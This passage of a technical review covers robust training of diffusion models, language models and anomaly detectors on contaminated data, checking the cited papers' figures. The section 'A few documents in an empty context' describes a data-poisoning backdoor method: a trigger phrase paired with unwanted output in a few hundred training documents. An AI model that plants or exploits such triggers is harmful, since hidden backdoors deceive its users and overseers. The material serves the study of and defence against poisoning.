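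They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on seven small sets of 6 to 17 pictures, replacing 45% of each set with unrelated images. Their score is the change in similarity to the clean pictures compared with training on clean data, so zero means no harm. The scheduled loss scored better than squared error on five of the seven sets, including a set of landscapes, where it raised the score from −0.38 to −0.06. On the other two, squared error had done almost no harm, and the scheduled loss lowered the score from −0.01 to −0.13 for photographs of a cat and from 0.00 to −0.22 for a toy.

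A similar test with speech used 16 recordings of each target speaker and 4 of someone else. Average similarity to the target voice fell only slightly with either loss, but squared error produced more samples that didn't sound like the target. An average quality score can therefore hide a small number of bad outputs.

### Weighting images by their mismatch

In *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising*, Li and Dong (2026) derive robust losses directly from the divergences. They start from the likelihood ratio at a single step, the true Gaussian density of x_{t−1} divided by the network's. The two Gaussians have the same covariance, so the log of this ratio is linear in x_{t−1}. When x_{t−1} is drawn from the network's Gaussian, the log ratio is therefore normal with mean −m and variance 2m, where m is the mismatch m_t defined above. The ratio itself is then lognormal,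 and its distribution depends only on m.

Every divergence in their class is an average of some function of this ratio, so at each step it becomes a function of m alone. For KL, that function is m. For Hellinger distance, the calculation needs the average square root of the ratio, which is exp(−m/2 + m/4) = exp(−m/4). In their scaling, the loss is

4(1 − exp(−m/4))

Its derivative with respect to m, exp(−m/4), is the image's weight in training. The weight is always 1 under KL, but under Hellinger it falls from 0.78 at m = 1 to 0.37 at m = 4 and 0.007 at m = 20. The negative exponential divergence has no simple formula, so the training code computes its weight numerically. For large m, this weight is approximately e/(4√m) times the Hellinger weight, so it is even smaller.

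An image's influence on the prediction is its weight multiplied by its error. Under the Hellinger loss, this product rises until the mismatch m reaches 2 and then falls towards zero, so the loss is redescending. The speckled photograph at step 100 has a mismatch of about 13.5 from the specks alone, so its Hellinger weight is 0.03.

All three losses are nearly identical when m is small, and Li and Dong assume that every mismatch is small in their asymptotic argument for adding up the separate steps. Results from Ho and colleagues suggest that the mismatches are not all small even for clean photographs. The denoising terms of their best CIFAR-10 model add up to 1.78 bits per value, or about 3,800 nats per image over 1,000 steps. The average mismatch is about 3.8, at which the Hellinger weight is 0.39. The mismatch is probably much larger at the lowest noise levels, because w_t is largest there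 and faint noise is hard to distinguish from fine detail.

Hellinger weighting therefore discounts clean images too, especially at low noise. Dropping w_t also reduces the emphasis on low-noise steps, which Ho and colleagues found improved image quality. Part of any gain might therefore be unrelated to outliers. The discount is more severe early in training. A network that predicts zero noise has a mismatch of about 31 at step 100 and a weight of 0.0004. Li and Dong acknowledge that such rapid decay may suppress useful examples at this stage.

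These figures use the squared error summed over all 3,072 values, as in the formula. Many implementations average over the values instead, which would make m thousands of times smaller and the Hellinger weight almost 1 for every image.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

To test the losses, Li and Dong trained a network of 35 million parameters for 100,000 steps on CIFAR-10. They corrupted up to 30% of the training images with a mixture of patches of noise, blur, black and white specks, and changes in contrast. They repeated each setting with three random seeds and computed FID between 5,000 generated images and the clean test set. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across seeds.

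| Contamination | KL | Hellinger | Negative exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.4 ± 12.3 | 31.8 ± 1.7 | 32.4 ± 2.4 |
| 10% | 48.8 ± 11.0 | 40.5 ± 5.7 | 39.8 ± 3.8 |
| 20% | 67.7 ± 32.6 | 66.5 ± 27.9 | 62.2 ± 18.3 |
| 30% | 93.0 ± 29.6 | 91.9 ± 33.4 | 77.5 ± 19.7 |

Contamination clearly harmed all three. At 30%, the negative exponential divergence's mean FID is 15.5 points lower than KL's, but that gap is smaller than the spread across seeds for either loss. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 20 points, so the results are compatible with no benefit. The Hellinger mean is only about one point better than KL's.

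Li and Dong also compared their losses with two simpler ones, a Huber loss and a capped squared error, using one seed. At 30% contamination, the FID was 56.2 for Hellinger, 55.1 for the negative exponential, 94.0 for Huber and 90.5 for the capped error. That seed was unusually favourable to the new losses. Given the three-seed means, the average FID on the other two seeds must have been about 110 for Hellinger and 89 for the negative exponential. The comparison also used default thresholds for the simpler losses, and Li and Dong note that tuning them might narrow the gap. On clean data, both simpler losses did better, with an FID of about 28 compared with about 32 for the new ones.

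A single-seed test on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories, gave mixed results. At 30% contamination, the FID was 98.0 for KL, 99.4 for Hellinger and 75.3 for the negative exponential. At 20%, Hellinger had the best FID, 53.9, compared with 64.3 for KL. The Hellinger and negative exponential weights decay at the same exponential rate, so the theory doesn't readily explain why only the negative exponential helped at 30%.

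The experiment is a limited test of KL for two reasons. Every run clipped the gradient of the whole batch, so even the KL runs had some protection against extreme updates. And FID against clean images rises both when a model generates clean subjects badly and when it accurately reproduces the corrupted training images. The KL samples contained visible patches of noise, which suggests the model had learned at least some of the corruption as normal content.

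### Robust diffusion for finding defects

In *RDDPM*, Moradi and Paynabar (2025) applied robust losses to anomaly segmentation, the task of marking the defective pixels in an image. Their method adds noise to a test image for 250 steps, removes the noise with the diffusion model and compares the result with the original. This works if the model restores defective areas to normal, but it may not do so if its training images contained similar defects.

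One approach treats diffusion training as a regression problem, since the network predicts noise from a noisy image, and has two robust versions. The first uses the Huber loss. The second uses least trimmed squares, which sorts the errors in each batch and ignores the largest. The reported experiments use the Huber version with δ = 0.2.

Moradi and Paynabar compared the robust model directly with an ordinary diffusion model on MVTec, a collection of photographs of industrial products and materials. They trained on 4,096 normal and 957 defective images. For defect types seen in training, the pixel-level AUC was 0.78 for the robust model and 0.76 for the ordinary one. For new defect types, it was 0.71 and 0.69. They give one figure per model and don't report how much results vary between runs, so it is hard to know whether a difference of 0.02 is meaningful.

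They obtained larger differences on images of grids and carpets, after artificially brightening parts of 20% of the training patches. The robust model's AUC was 0.64 on grids and 0.57 on carpets, compared with 0.56 and 0.49 for DiffusionAD, the better of two other diffusion-based detectors. DiffusionAD also reconstructs images differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The robust model detected defects better than both other detectors even when the training data were clean, so resistance to contamination can't explain all of its advantage.

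## Language models: noisy text and the log loss

A blood-sugar reading can lie 20 standard deviations from the mean, but words have no distance from a centre, so a wrong word is an outlier only in the sense that the model gave it a low probability. The log loss on that word can be arbitrarily large, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's logits is bounded.

### A bounded gradient at the output layer

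A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, p_j = exp(z_j)/Σ exp(z_i). If the next token in the training text is y, the loss is −log p_y, and its gradient with respect to the logits is

p − e_y

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e_y has a 1 in position y and 0 everywhere else. The squared length of this vector is (1 − p_y)² plus the sum of the other squared probabilities. Each of these two parts is at most 1, so the length is at most √2, or about 1.41.

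If p_y falls from one in a thousand to one in a trillion, the loss rises from 6.9 to 27.6 nats, but the gradient hardly changes. Its length is close to 1 if the model spreads the remaining probability over many tokens, and close to 1.41 if nearly all of it is on one other token. In this respect an improbable token resembles an outlier under a Laplace distribution, which pulls on the centre equally hard at any distance.

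With a softmax, the gradient of the log loss at the output layer stays bounded even when the model gives the observed token a tiny probability p_y. The gradient is −∇p_y/p_y, and ∇p_y shrinks in proportion to p_y, so the two cancel. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) and *Error Norm Truncation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) both write the gradient in this form but conclude that it becomes very large when p_y is tiny.

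The gradient with respect to the parameters has no such fixed limit. By the chain rule, it is Jᵀ(p − e_y), where the matrix J contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every parameter. The gradient's length is at most √2 times the norm of J, which depends on the network's weights and activations and can grow during training.

The bound also doesn't limit the final fit, because many small steps can add up to a large change. A very simple language model might store separate probabilities for each context (the preceding tokens). Maximum likelihood sets these probabilities to the observed frequencies. If 10 of the 1,000 continuations of a context are errors, the model gives errors a probability of 1% there. If a context occurs only in corrupted documents, the corrupted continuation gets a probability of 100%, however large the rest of the corpus is. Real networks share parameters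 between contexts, so they match the frequencies less exactly. Still, the contamination fraction within a context is often a better guide to the damage than the fraction in the whole corpus.

### Headlines with invented facts

In some datasets, good and bad examples have the same kinds of context. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) studied Gigaword, a dataset for training models to write headlines from news text. They checked 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text. In one example, the text reported that Microsoft was unveiling a new operating system, and the headline added that it would be available on Thursday. A model can give such headlines a high probability only if it sometimes generates a day that the text doesn't mention.

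The loss, summed over the whole headline, averaged 34.3 for headlines with new facts and 20.5 for the others. Over 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained new facts. Based on these averages, the 35% of headlines with new facts contributed about 47% of the total loss. This is much less lopsided than the two-cluster example, where 1% of the points contributed 59%. The main problem here is that bad examples are so common that a model that fits the dataset accurately will invent facts in about a third of its headlines.

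### Loss truncation

Kang and Hashimoto's remedy, loss truncation, drops the training examples with the highest loss:

1. Train on all the data with the ordinary log loss for a while, which they call hotstarting. Early losses are a poor guide to quality, and even a headline with an invented fact can teach the model grammar.
2. Keep a record of the losses on the last 10,000 examples, and use it to estimate the threshold that a chosen fraction c of them exceed.
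3. In each later batch, set the loss of every example above the threshold to zero and update the model on the rest.

The threshold moves as the model changes, so an example that the model drops at one stage can return later.

The method's justification is a bound on total variation distance, which, unlike KL, changes little when a small share of the data is bad. Let p be the data distribution, p_t the distribution left after removing any fraction c of it, and p_θ the model. Removing the fraction c changes the total variation distance by at most c. Pinsker's inequality says that the square of the total variation distance is at most half the KL divergence. Together these give

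TV(p, p_θ) ≤ c + √(KL(p_t ‖ p_θ)/2)

Kang and Hashimoto state a looser, squared version:

TV(p, p_θ)² ≤ KL(p_t ‖ p_θ)/2 + 2c + c²

In the two-cluster example, the KL divergence from the contaminated data to the clean model is 1.94, so Pinsker's inequality alone shows only that the total variation distance is below 0.985. Removing the 1% of outliers brings the KL divergence to zero, and the first bound falls to 0.01, almost exactly the true distance.

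The bound is much less useful for the main experiment, which used c = 0.6. The constant 2c + c² is then 1.56, and total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the squared version of the bound guarantees nothing. The tighter version can't go below 0.6. Dropping 60% of the examples when about 35% are bad also discards at least 38% of the good ones.

Kang and Hashimoto used an LSTM, a recurrent network of a kind that transformers have since largely replaced. They scored it with HUSE, which combines human ratings and model probabilities to estimate how hard it is to distinguish generated headlines from real ones. The score rose from 0.55 with the log loss to 0.58 with truncation. Its quality component rose from 0.58 to 0.70, while its diversity component fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

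To improve factual accuracy, an added selection step generated many headlines and picked one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. Crowd workers rated these headlines 3.79 on average, compared with 3.63 for the human-written ones and 3.51 for the log-loss model with beam search, a standard method for finding high-probability text. The human-written headlines scored low partly because many of them contained unsupported facts. The comparison didn't include a log-loss model with the same selection step, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from truncation. The selection step also cut the diversity score to 0.12.

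### Reducing the weight of single tokens

Ji and colleagues object that dropping whole examples can remove entire kinds of text. Long passages usually have a higher total loss because they contain more tokens, so truncation tends to remove them. When they trained a story generator with loss truncation, its stories averaged 384 tokens, compared with 511 under the ordinary log loss. They also found it hard to decide how long the hotstart should last.

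Their alternative, TaiLr, keeps every example but multiplies each token's log loss by a weight:

w = p_y / (γ + (1 − γ)p_y)

Training treats w as a constant when it computes the gradient. At γ = 0 every weight is 1, which gives the ordinary log loss. At γ = 1 the weight is p_y. With γ = 0.1, a token with probability 0.5 has weight 0.91, and one with probability 0.01 has weight 0.09.

The derivation starts from the fact that the total variation distance between two distributions over sequences is at most the expected sum of the distances at each token. Calculating those distances requires the true probability of each possible next token, but the training text shows only which token occurred. Ji and colleagues therefore replace the true distribution with a mixture that gives weight γ to the observed token and the rest to the model's own prediction. A small γ makes the estimate less noisy but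 more biased.

The weighted gradient is the same as that of the loss

−log(γ + (1 − γ)p_y)/(1 − γ)

which is never above −log(γ)/(1 − γ), or 2.56 nats at γ = 0.1. TaiLr therefore puts a ceiling on the loss as well as shrinking the gradient. Suppose 90% of the continuations of a context are one token and 10% are another. The log loss fits 90% and 10%, while this loss fits about 98.9% and 1.1%. That is an improvement if the less common token is an error, but the effect is the same if it is a valid synonym.

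Predictions are unreliable early in training, so Ji and colleagues also set a minimum weight. Their best translation model used γ = 0.1 and a minimum of 0.3, which applies to every token with a probability below about 0.04. With these settings, the less common token in the example would get about 3.2%.

They compared TaiLr with the log loss and loss truncation on three tasks. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, and headlines with ROUGE-L, a similar measure. They scored stories with Mauve, which compares the distribution of generated text with that of human text. Higher is better in each row.

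| Task | Log loss | Loss truncation | TaiLr |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 34.27 | 34.48 | 35.05 |
| Headlines (ROUGE-L) | 35.70 | 35.85 | 36.24 |
| Stories (Mauve) | 56.42 | 45.35 | 64.64 |

The gains on translation and headlines are small. These tests also used ordinary datasets with an unknown amount of noise, so they measure output quality more directly than resistance to contamination.

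Both methods use only a token's probability. Li and colleagues note that a low probability can mean either that the token is wrong or that many continuations are possible. After "She was born in", the correct town may have a very low probability because there are so many towns. They instead discard tokens for which the vector p − e_y is long. This vector is also the gradient at the output layer, although they present it as a measure of prediction error. Its length is near 1 when many towns are plausible and near 1.41 when the model gives nearly all the probability to a different word. In translation experiments with up to 50% added noise, their method scored more than 2 BLEU points above the ordinary log loss. But the length can also be near 1.41 for a fact that is true and surprising.

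Giving improbable tokens less weight has since spread to fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on selected examples. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes the loss −p_y as recently popularised for this purpose. Up to a constant, this loss equals TaiLr's at γ = 1, and for a fully flexible model the best fit puts all the probability on the most common continuation. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that losses of this kind consistently did better than the log loss when the model was already strong at the task. The log loss did better when the model was weak, presumably because a weak model's low probabilities are poor evidence that the text is wrong.

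### Random text in pretraining

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses text from the web, some of which is gibberish from decoding errors and broken pages. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* that such text did surprisingly little harm. They trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on a web corpus of about 8 billion tokens. They added random tokens amounting to 1%, 5% or 20% of the data, drawn almost uniformly from the whole vocabulary, and measured the loss on clean text.

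With 5% noise, the clean loss rose by about 0.2%, and with 20% noise it rose by about 1%. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with more noise also had less training on clean text. Adjusting for this made the differences even smaller.

Part of the explanation is that a finite vocabulary limits the loss on random text. A model that gives each of 50,256 tokens the same probability has a loss of 10.8 nats on any token. Mixing 5% of this uniform distribution into every prediction would keep the loss on any noise token below 13.9 nats and raise the loss on a clean token by at most 0.051 nats. The actual increase of 0.2% was smaller, at about 0.006 nats for a clean loss of about 3 nats per token, which is typical of a model this size. The models must therefore have used the context to separate noise from ordinary text.

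Ru and colleagues build their theory on this separation. They assume that clean text and noise have disjoint supports, meaning that no combination of preceding tokens and next token can occur in both. The best prediction after a clean context is then the same with or without the noise, and the training loss splits into two parts:

(1 − ε) × (loss on clean text) + ε × (loss on noise)

A model with enough capacity could minimise both parts at once. A limited model might have to give up some accuracy on clean text to fit the noise better. Ru and colleagues show that this isn't worthwhile if ε is small and the improvement on noise is slight compared with the loss of accuracy. The improvement is slight for random text because no model can predict it well. However, they measure this trade-off from models they had already trained, so the theory explains the small effect better than it predicts its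 size.

They apply the same reasoning to multilingual models. French text differs from English text, but a model can usually identify the language from the context, so learning French need not make it worse at English.

To test the theory, they used noise that was easier to learn. Each token in the vocabulary has a number, and they picked the noise tokens by drawing numbers from a Gaussian, so the noise used only a small part of the vocabulary. As they expected, at 5% noise, the Gaussian noise raised the clean loss less than the nearly uniform noise did.

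Accuracy on other tasks didn't follow the same pattern. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on four text-classification tasks. The researchers kept the language model fixed and trained only a classifier on its internal features.

| Noise in pretraining | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16 | 71.02 |
| 1% random | 71.28 | 71.55 |
| 5% random | 71.13 | 70.93 |
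| 20% random | 71.26 | 71.26 |
| 5% Gaussian | 69.78 | 71.08 |

Random noise made no clear difference to the linear classifier's accuracy. Gaussian noise had less effect on the clean loss but lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points, and more than half of that drop came from a single sentiment task. The drop disappeared when the classifier was a small neural network, so the features probably still contained the relevant information, but in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use as well. The next-token loss therefore doesn't capture all the harm that noise does.

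### When noise makes training fail

Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) reported a less reassuring result in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*. They trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on text with random tokens mixed in, using 20 random seeds for each setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats per token above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. No run on clean data diverged.

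The type of noise strongly affected how often training diverged. Divergence was more common when the noise came from a small set of tokens than when it came from the whole vocabulary of 200,000. Real noise can also have a narrow range, since strings such as file hashes use only a few characters. When the noise used five tokens, the choice of tokens made almost no difference, even between very common tokens and ones that never appeared in the clean text. Inserting noise between the original tokens caused divergence more often than overwriting them.

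With five-token noise, deeper models diverged far more often, while wider ones diverged only slightly more often. In the deepest model, which had 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters, 3 of 20 runs diverged at 5% noise, compared with none of 20 on clean data. If noise had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence. The main evidence for an effect is that divergence rose steadily with more noise and more layers. In a smaller model with 10 layers, no runs diverged at 30% noise and all of them did at 70%.

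These failures occurred even though the researchers clipped the gradient of each batch to a maximum length of 1. One likely reason clipping didn't prevent them is that clipping a whole batch shrinks the clean contributions too. Another is that the optimiser, AdamW, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so making all the gradients smaller has little effect on the steps it takes.

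The failures developed in the network's attention layers. These layers compute scores, called attention logits, that determine how much each token draws on the others. If the scores become too large, nearly all the attention goes to a single token, and training becomes unstable. In settings where noise caused divergence, the largest scores exceeded about 1,800. An excessive learning rate caused divergence only when they exceeded about 4,000, so the scores can help engineers identify why a run failed.

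Normalising the vectors that produce these scores, a technique called QK-layernorm, eliminated every divergence, even at 70% noise. But among runs that stayed stable, those with more noise still had a higher loss on clean tokens, and Zhang and colleagues recommend cleaning the data where possible.

### Why the two studies differ

Ru and colleagues placed the noise in separate text, so a model could identify it from the context. Zhang and colleagues inserted it into ordinary documents, where a noise token can follow any clean word, so the disjoint-support argument doesn't apply. If 5% of the tokens are random insertions, the best prediction assigns about 5% of its probability to noise at every position, and later predictions must be made from a context that contains noise.

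The noise also differed. Zhang and colleagues criticise the earlier study for drawing its noise from the whole vocabulary, the kind they found less likely to cause divergence. The earlier study's main models also had only 12 layers.

The learning rates also differed widely, peaking at 0.0006 in the GPT-2 experiments and 0.0185 in the later ones. The gap is smaller than it looks because Zhang and colleagues used a scheme that lowers the rate in wider layers. Under the usual rule, the main weight matrices of their 35-layer model would have had a peak rate of about 0.0023, roughly four times the GPT-2 rate. Their settings were stable on clean data but not far from the limit, since training a 540-million-parameter model on clean data also began to fail at roughly two to three times their learning rate.

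Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. Ru and colleagues trained one model for each noise level and reported its loss, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted how often training failed. If each run had a 15% chance of diverging, three runs would all succeed 61% of the time. Noise could therefore have a small average effect on the loss and still make an occasional run fail, which can be very expensive for a large model.

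### How the damage grows with the amount of noise

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) examines how quickly the loss on clean text grows with the contamination fraction ε. If the training loss is a smooth function of the parameters and training reaches its minimum, a small ε moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, as the influence function predicts. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only in proportion to ε². In the two-cluster example, when the mean is fitted with the variance fixed at 1, the clean loss rises by 0.02 nats at 1% contamination and 0.08 nats at 2%.

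They also compared language models trained on corrupted text with clean models of the same design, using perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to a power of ε, but here the power was generally not 2. It was near 1 early in training, then fell in smaller models and rose in larger ones. Ru and colleagues' approximate figures, 0.2% at 5% noise and 1% at 20%, correspond to a power of about 1.2, also not 2.

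If the power is near 1, halving the noise only halves the damage, whereas the smooth theory predicts a reduction to a quarter. Removing the last traces of noise therefore helps more than the smooth theory predicts. Halder and colleagues attribute the difference to directions in parameter space that clean text constrains only weakly, where a little bad data can move the model a long way. They prove that a mechanism of this kind produces fractional powers in a simplified regression model, but the idea that it applies to language models is still a hypothesis.

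### A few documents in an empty context

Random noise competes with clean text in the same contexts or forms a recognisable category of its own, but deliberate poisoning can target contexts that don't occur in clean text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added training documents in which an unusual phrase was followed by unwanted output. A few hundred of these documents had a similar effect on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The models behaved normally when the phrase was absent.

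In the simple model with separate probabilities for each context, more clean text need not help. If clean documents never contain the phrase, all the text that follows it is contaminated, whatever the size of the corpus. A real network still needs enough examples to learn the connection, since each one changes it only by a limited amount, and 100 documents were too few. In related experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

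Poisoned text can also shift answers to ordinary questions. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that small amounts of slanted public discussion made models more likely to prefer one named entity over another. Before fine-tuning, the shift was about the same in models of different sizes. After the same fine-tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

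## How contamination changes what a model treats as normal

Engineers also use generative models to detect anomalies such as machine faults, fraudulent payments and network intrusions. They fit a model to data they believe to be normal, give each new point an anomaly score, and flag points that score above a threshold. The negative log-likelihood is a natural score because it is high where the training data were sparse.

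Few people label anomalies in advance, so training data usually contain some. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, describe this with Huber's contamination model. They report that the median share of anomalies is 5% across the 57 datasets in the ADBench benchmark.

Contamination can cause three kinds of error:

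- The threshold moves outward, so the detector misses mild anomalies that it would otherwise catch.
- The outliers distort the fit so much that they no longer stand out from it, which statisticians call masking.
- The fit moves away from some of the clean points, and the detector flags them, which statisticians call swamping.

### The three-standard-deviation rule

Suppose a detector fits a Gaussian and flags any value more than three fitted standard deviations from the fitted mean. If it trains on clean data from N(0, 1), it flags values below -3 or above 3, including 0.27% of the clean ones. The table shows what happens when the training data also contain outliers around 20.

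| Contamination | Fitted mean | Fitted standard deviation | Upper cutoff | Distance from the mean to 20, in fitted standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 2.23 | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 1 | 4.47 | 14.4 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 2 | 6.08 | 20.2 | 2.96 |

At 1% contamination, the detector still catches the outliers at 20 but misses a value of 5 or 6. It also flags almost no clean values, and an operator could mistake this drop in false alarms for an improvement. At 10%, the cutoff rises above 20 and the detector misses about 60% of the outliers, an effect called masking.

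In this example, the fitted standard deviation grows along with the shift in the mean, which prevents swamping. Swamping does occur if the width of the normal region is fixed. At 10% contamination, a detector that flags anything more than 3 units from the training mean would accept values from −1 to 5, so it would flag 16% of clean values but accept a reading of 4.

Moving the outliers further away hardly makes them easier to catch. If d is the distance between the two clusters, the outliers' centre lies (1 − ε)d from the fitted mean, and the gap between the clusters contributes ε(1 − ε)d² to the fitted variance. Measured in fitted standard deviations, the distance is therefore at most

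(1 − ε)d / √(ε(1 − ε)d²) = √((1 − ε)/ε)

The d cancels, leaving a limit of 9.9 at 1% contamination, 4.4 at 5% and exactly 3 at 10%. The rule can therefore never flag the centre of a cluster that makes up 10% of the data, even if the cluster lies at 20 million. The same formula applies to one bad reading in a sample of n, where ε = 1/n and the limit is √(n − 1). In a batch of ten, no reading can be more than three fitted standard deviations from the mean, so a laboratory using this rule on batches of ten would never flag an outlier.

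When data has more features, smaller clusters of outliers can go undetected. Ordinary variation adds up across features, so a Gaussian detector with 100 features needs a much higher threshold to keep false alarms at 0.27%. A typical member of a distant cluster then falls below that threshold once the cluster exceeds about 2% of the data.

### Detectors that learn a second normal region

A detector whose fitted density can have several peaks fails differently, by accepting outliers once they are common enough in the training data. Suppose it learns the contaminated density exactly and flags any value with a loss above 5.42 nats, the clean model's loss at three standard deviations from its mean. At 1% contamination, the centre of the outlier cluster has a loss of 5.52, just above the threshold, so the detector still flags every outlier. At 2% it accepts 72% of them, and at 10% it accepts 96%.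 A value of 5 has a loss of about 13.5 at all three levels, so the detector always flags it.

The flexible detector misses only anomalies that resemble the contaminants. The flow trained on digits with 1% photographs was similarly weak at detecting unseen photographs. The Gaussian detector at 1% contamination does almost the reverse, catching the outliers at 20 but missing a value of 5.

For the detector to miss them, the contaminants also have to resemble each other. If the 10% were spread evenly over a range 1,000 units wide, each would have a loss of about 9.2, and the detector would flag them all. Repeated examples of one fault therefore do more harm than the same number of different faults, unless the model memorises individual training points.

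### What AUC leaves out

Most published comparisons report the AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks anomalies against normal points, so a badly placed threshold doesn't affect it. At 10% contamination, the Gaussian detector misses 60% of the outliers at 20, yet its AUC on them is practically 1 because they are all much further from the fitted mean than the clean values. AUC is a reasonable measure if the user has clean, labelled data for setting the threshold. If the threshold comes from the contaminated fit, the detector may perform much worse than its AUC suggests.

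### Defective products in the training photographs

In *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination*, Das and Bhuyan (2026) compared seven detectors on two collections of product photographs, MVTec AD with 15 categories and VisA with 12. They added strong random noise to defective images from the test set, then used these images to contaminate 10%, 15% or 20% of the normal training set. The table gives average AUCs for four of the detectors.

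| Detector | MVTec AD, 10% | MVTec AD, 15% | MVTec AD, 20% | VisA, 10% | VisA, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaDiM | 0.694 | 0.582 | 0.497 | 0.711 | 0.554 |
| PatchCore | 0.805 | 0.735 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.656 |
| ADL | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.845 | 0.807 |
| New method | 0.957 | 0.947 | 0.929 | 0.908 | 0.874 |

PaDiM fits a Gaussian to the image features at each image position, and at 20% contamination it does no better than guessing on MVTec AD. PatchCore stores features of the training images and measures how far a new image is from its nearest match. ADL trains on artificial defects and gives less weight to training images with a high loss. The new method builds on ADL, combines three anomaly scores and also learns from ten labelled defective images per category. Those labels give it an advantage unrelated to robustness, so ADL's results are a better measure of what reweighting achieves.

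The results varied widely between categories. On leather, PaDiM's AUC fell only from 0.950 at 10% contamination to 0.935 at 20%. On transistors it fell from 0.408 to 0.196, so PaDiM usually ranked defective transistors as more normal than good ones. A widened Gaussian can't explain this by itself, because in the one-dimensional example the fitted mean stays closer to the clean centre than to the outliers' centre as long as outliers are the minority. DestSeg, another detector that trains on artificial defects, had an AUC of 1.000 on leather and bottles at every contamination level.

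The method of contamination can matter as much as the amount. Patra and Ben Taieb also tested PatchCore on VisA with 10% contamination, and its AUC was 0.27 instead of 0.72. They copied defective test images into the training set and left the originals in the test set, so PatchCore could match those originals to identical images in its memory. VisA has 8,659 training images and 1,200 defective test images, so 10% contamination would put about 72% of the defective images in both sets. If PatchCore rated all of those as less anomalous than every normal image and detected the other 28% perfectly, its AUC would be 0.28. The same calculation for MVTec AD gives 0.71, and PatchCore scored 0.705. These low AUCs therefore probably measure how well PatchCore recognises identical images and are a poor guide to how it would treat a new defect of the same kind.

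### Correcting the scores of a finished detector

A company that buys a detector may be unable to retrain it or inspect its training data. For this situation, Patra and Ben Taieb propose EPHAD, which combines the detector's output with a second opinion, T(x), that is higher for points that seem normal:

log p_new(x) = log p(x) + T(x)/β − log Z

The constant Z keeps the total probability at one and doesn't affect the ranking. A smaller β gives the second opinion more weight. In the two-peaked model with 10% contamination, for example, the centre of the outlier cluster has a loss of 3.2, below the threshold of 5.42. If T is 0 for clean values and −5β for outliers, the correction raises that loss to 8.1. Patra and Ben Taieb prove that the correction brings the density closer to the clean one, in KL divergence, exactly when the average of T(x)/β over clean data exceeds log Z. A misleading second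 opinion can fail this condition and make the detector worse.

For photographs, the second assessment came from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP compared each image with descriptions of normal and abnormal examples. The table shows the AUC at 10% contamination for FastFlow, a detector based on a normalising flow, with β = 0.5.

| Dataset | FastFlow alone | CLIP alone | Combined |
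|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| MVTec AD | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| VisA | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| MPDD (metal parts) | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Real-IAD (industrial products) | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The gain on CIFAR-10 is the largest, but CLIP alone scored higher than the combination, so there was no reason to keep the contaminated detector. The results on MVTec AD and VisA are better evidence for the method, because the combination beat both of its parts. On MPDD and Real-IAD, CLIP was much weaker than FastFlow, and adding it lowered FastFlow's score. Setting β automatically from the two sources' confidence reduced this loss, with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.81.

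With CLIP, performance stayed nearly constant as contamination rose from 5% to 15%. This is expected, since CLIP never trained on the contaminated data.

Patra and Ben Taieb also tested detectors on 26 tabular datasets, and the results show that the contamination fraction alone predicts little about how well a detector performs. One detector, the local outlier factor (LOF), compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. With 10% contamination and no correction, LOF had an AUC of 0.999 on a dataset of wines and 0.149 on one of handwritten digits.

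### Score matching and teacher-based filtering

Some detectors learn the data score, the gradient of the log density, instead of the density itself. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Livernoche, Zan and Rabbany, 2026) trains a network to learn this gradient by predicting added noise, as a diffusion model does. The anomaly score is the gradient's length, which is large where the density falls steeply and zero at the top of a peak.

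Contaminants cause difficulty because they form their own peaks. In the running example, if the added noise has a standard deviation of 1, the noisy clean data follow N(0, 2), and the gradient of the log density at 20 has length 10. With outliers in the training data, the noisy density near 20 is almost exactly ε times that of N(20, 2), whose gradient at 20 is zero. Taking the logarithm turns the factor ε into an added constant, which the gradient removes, so the result is the same at 1% contamination as at 10%.

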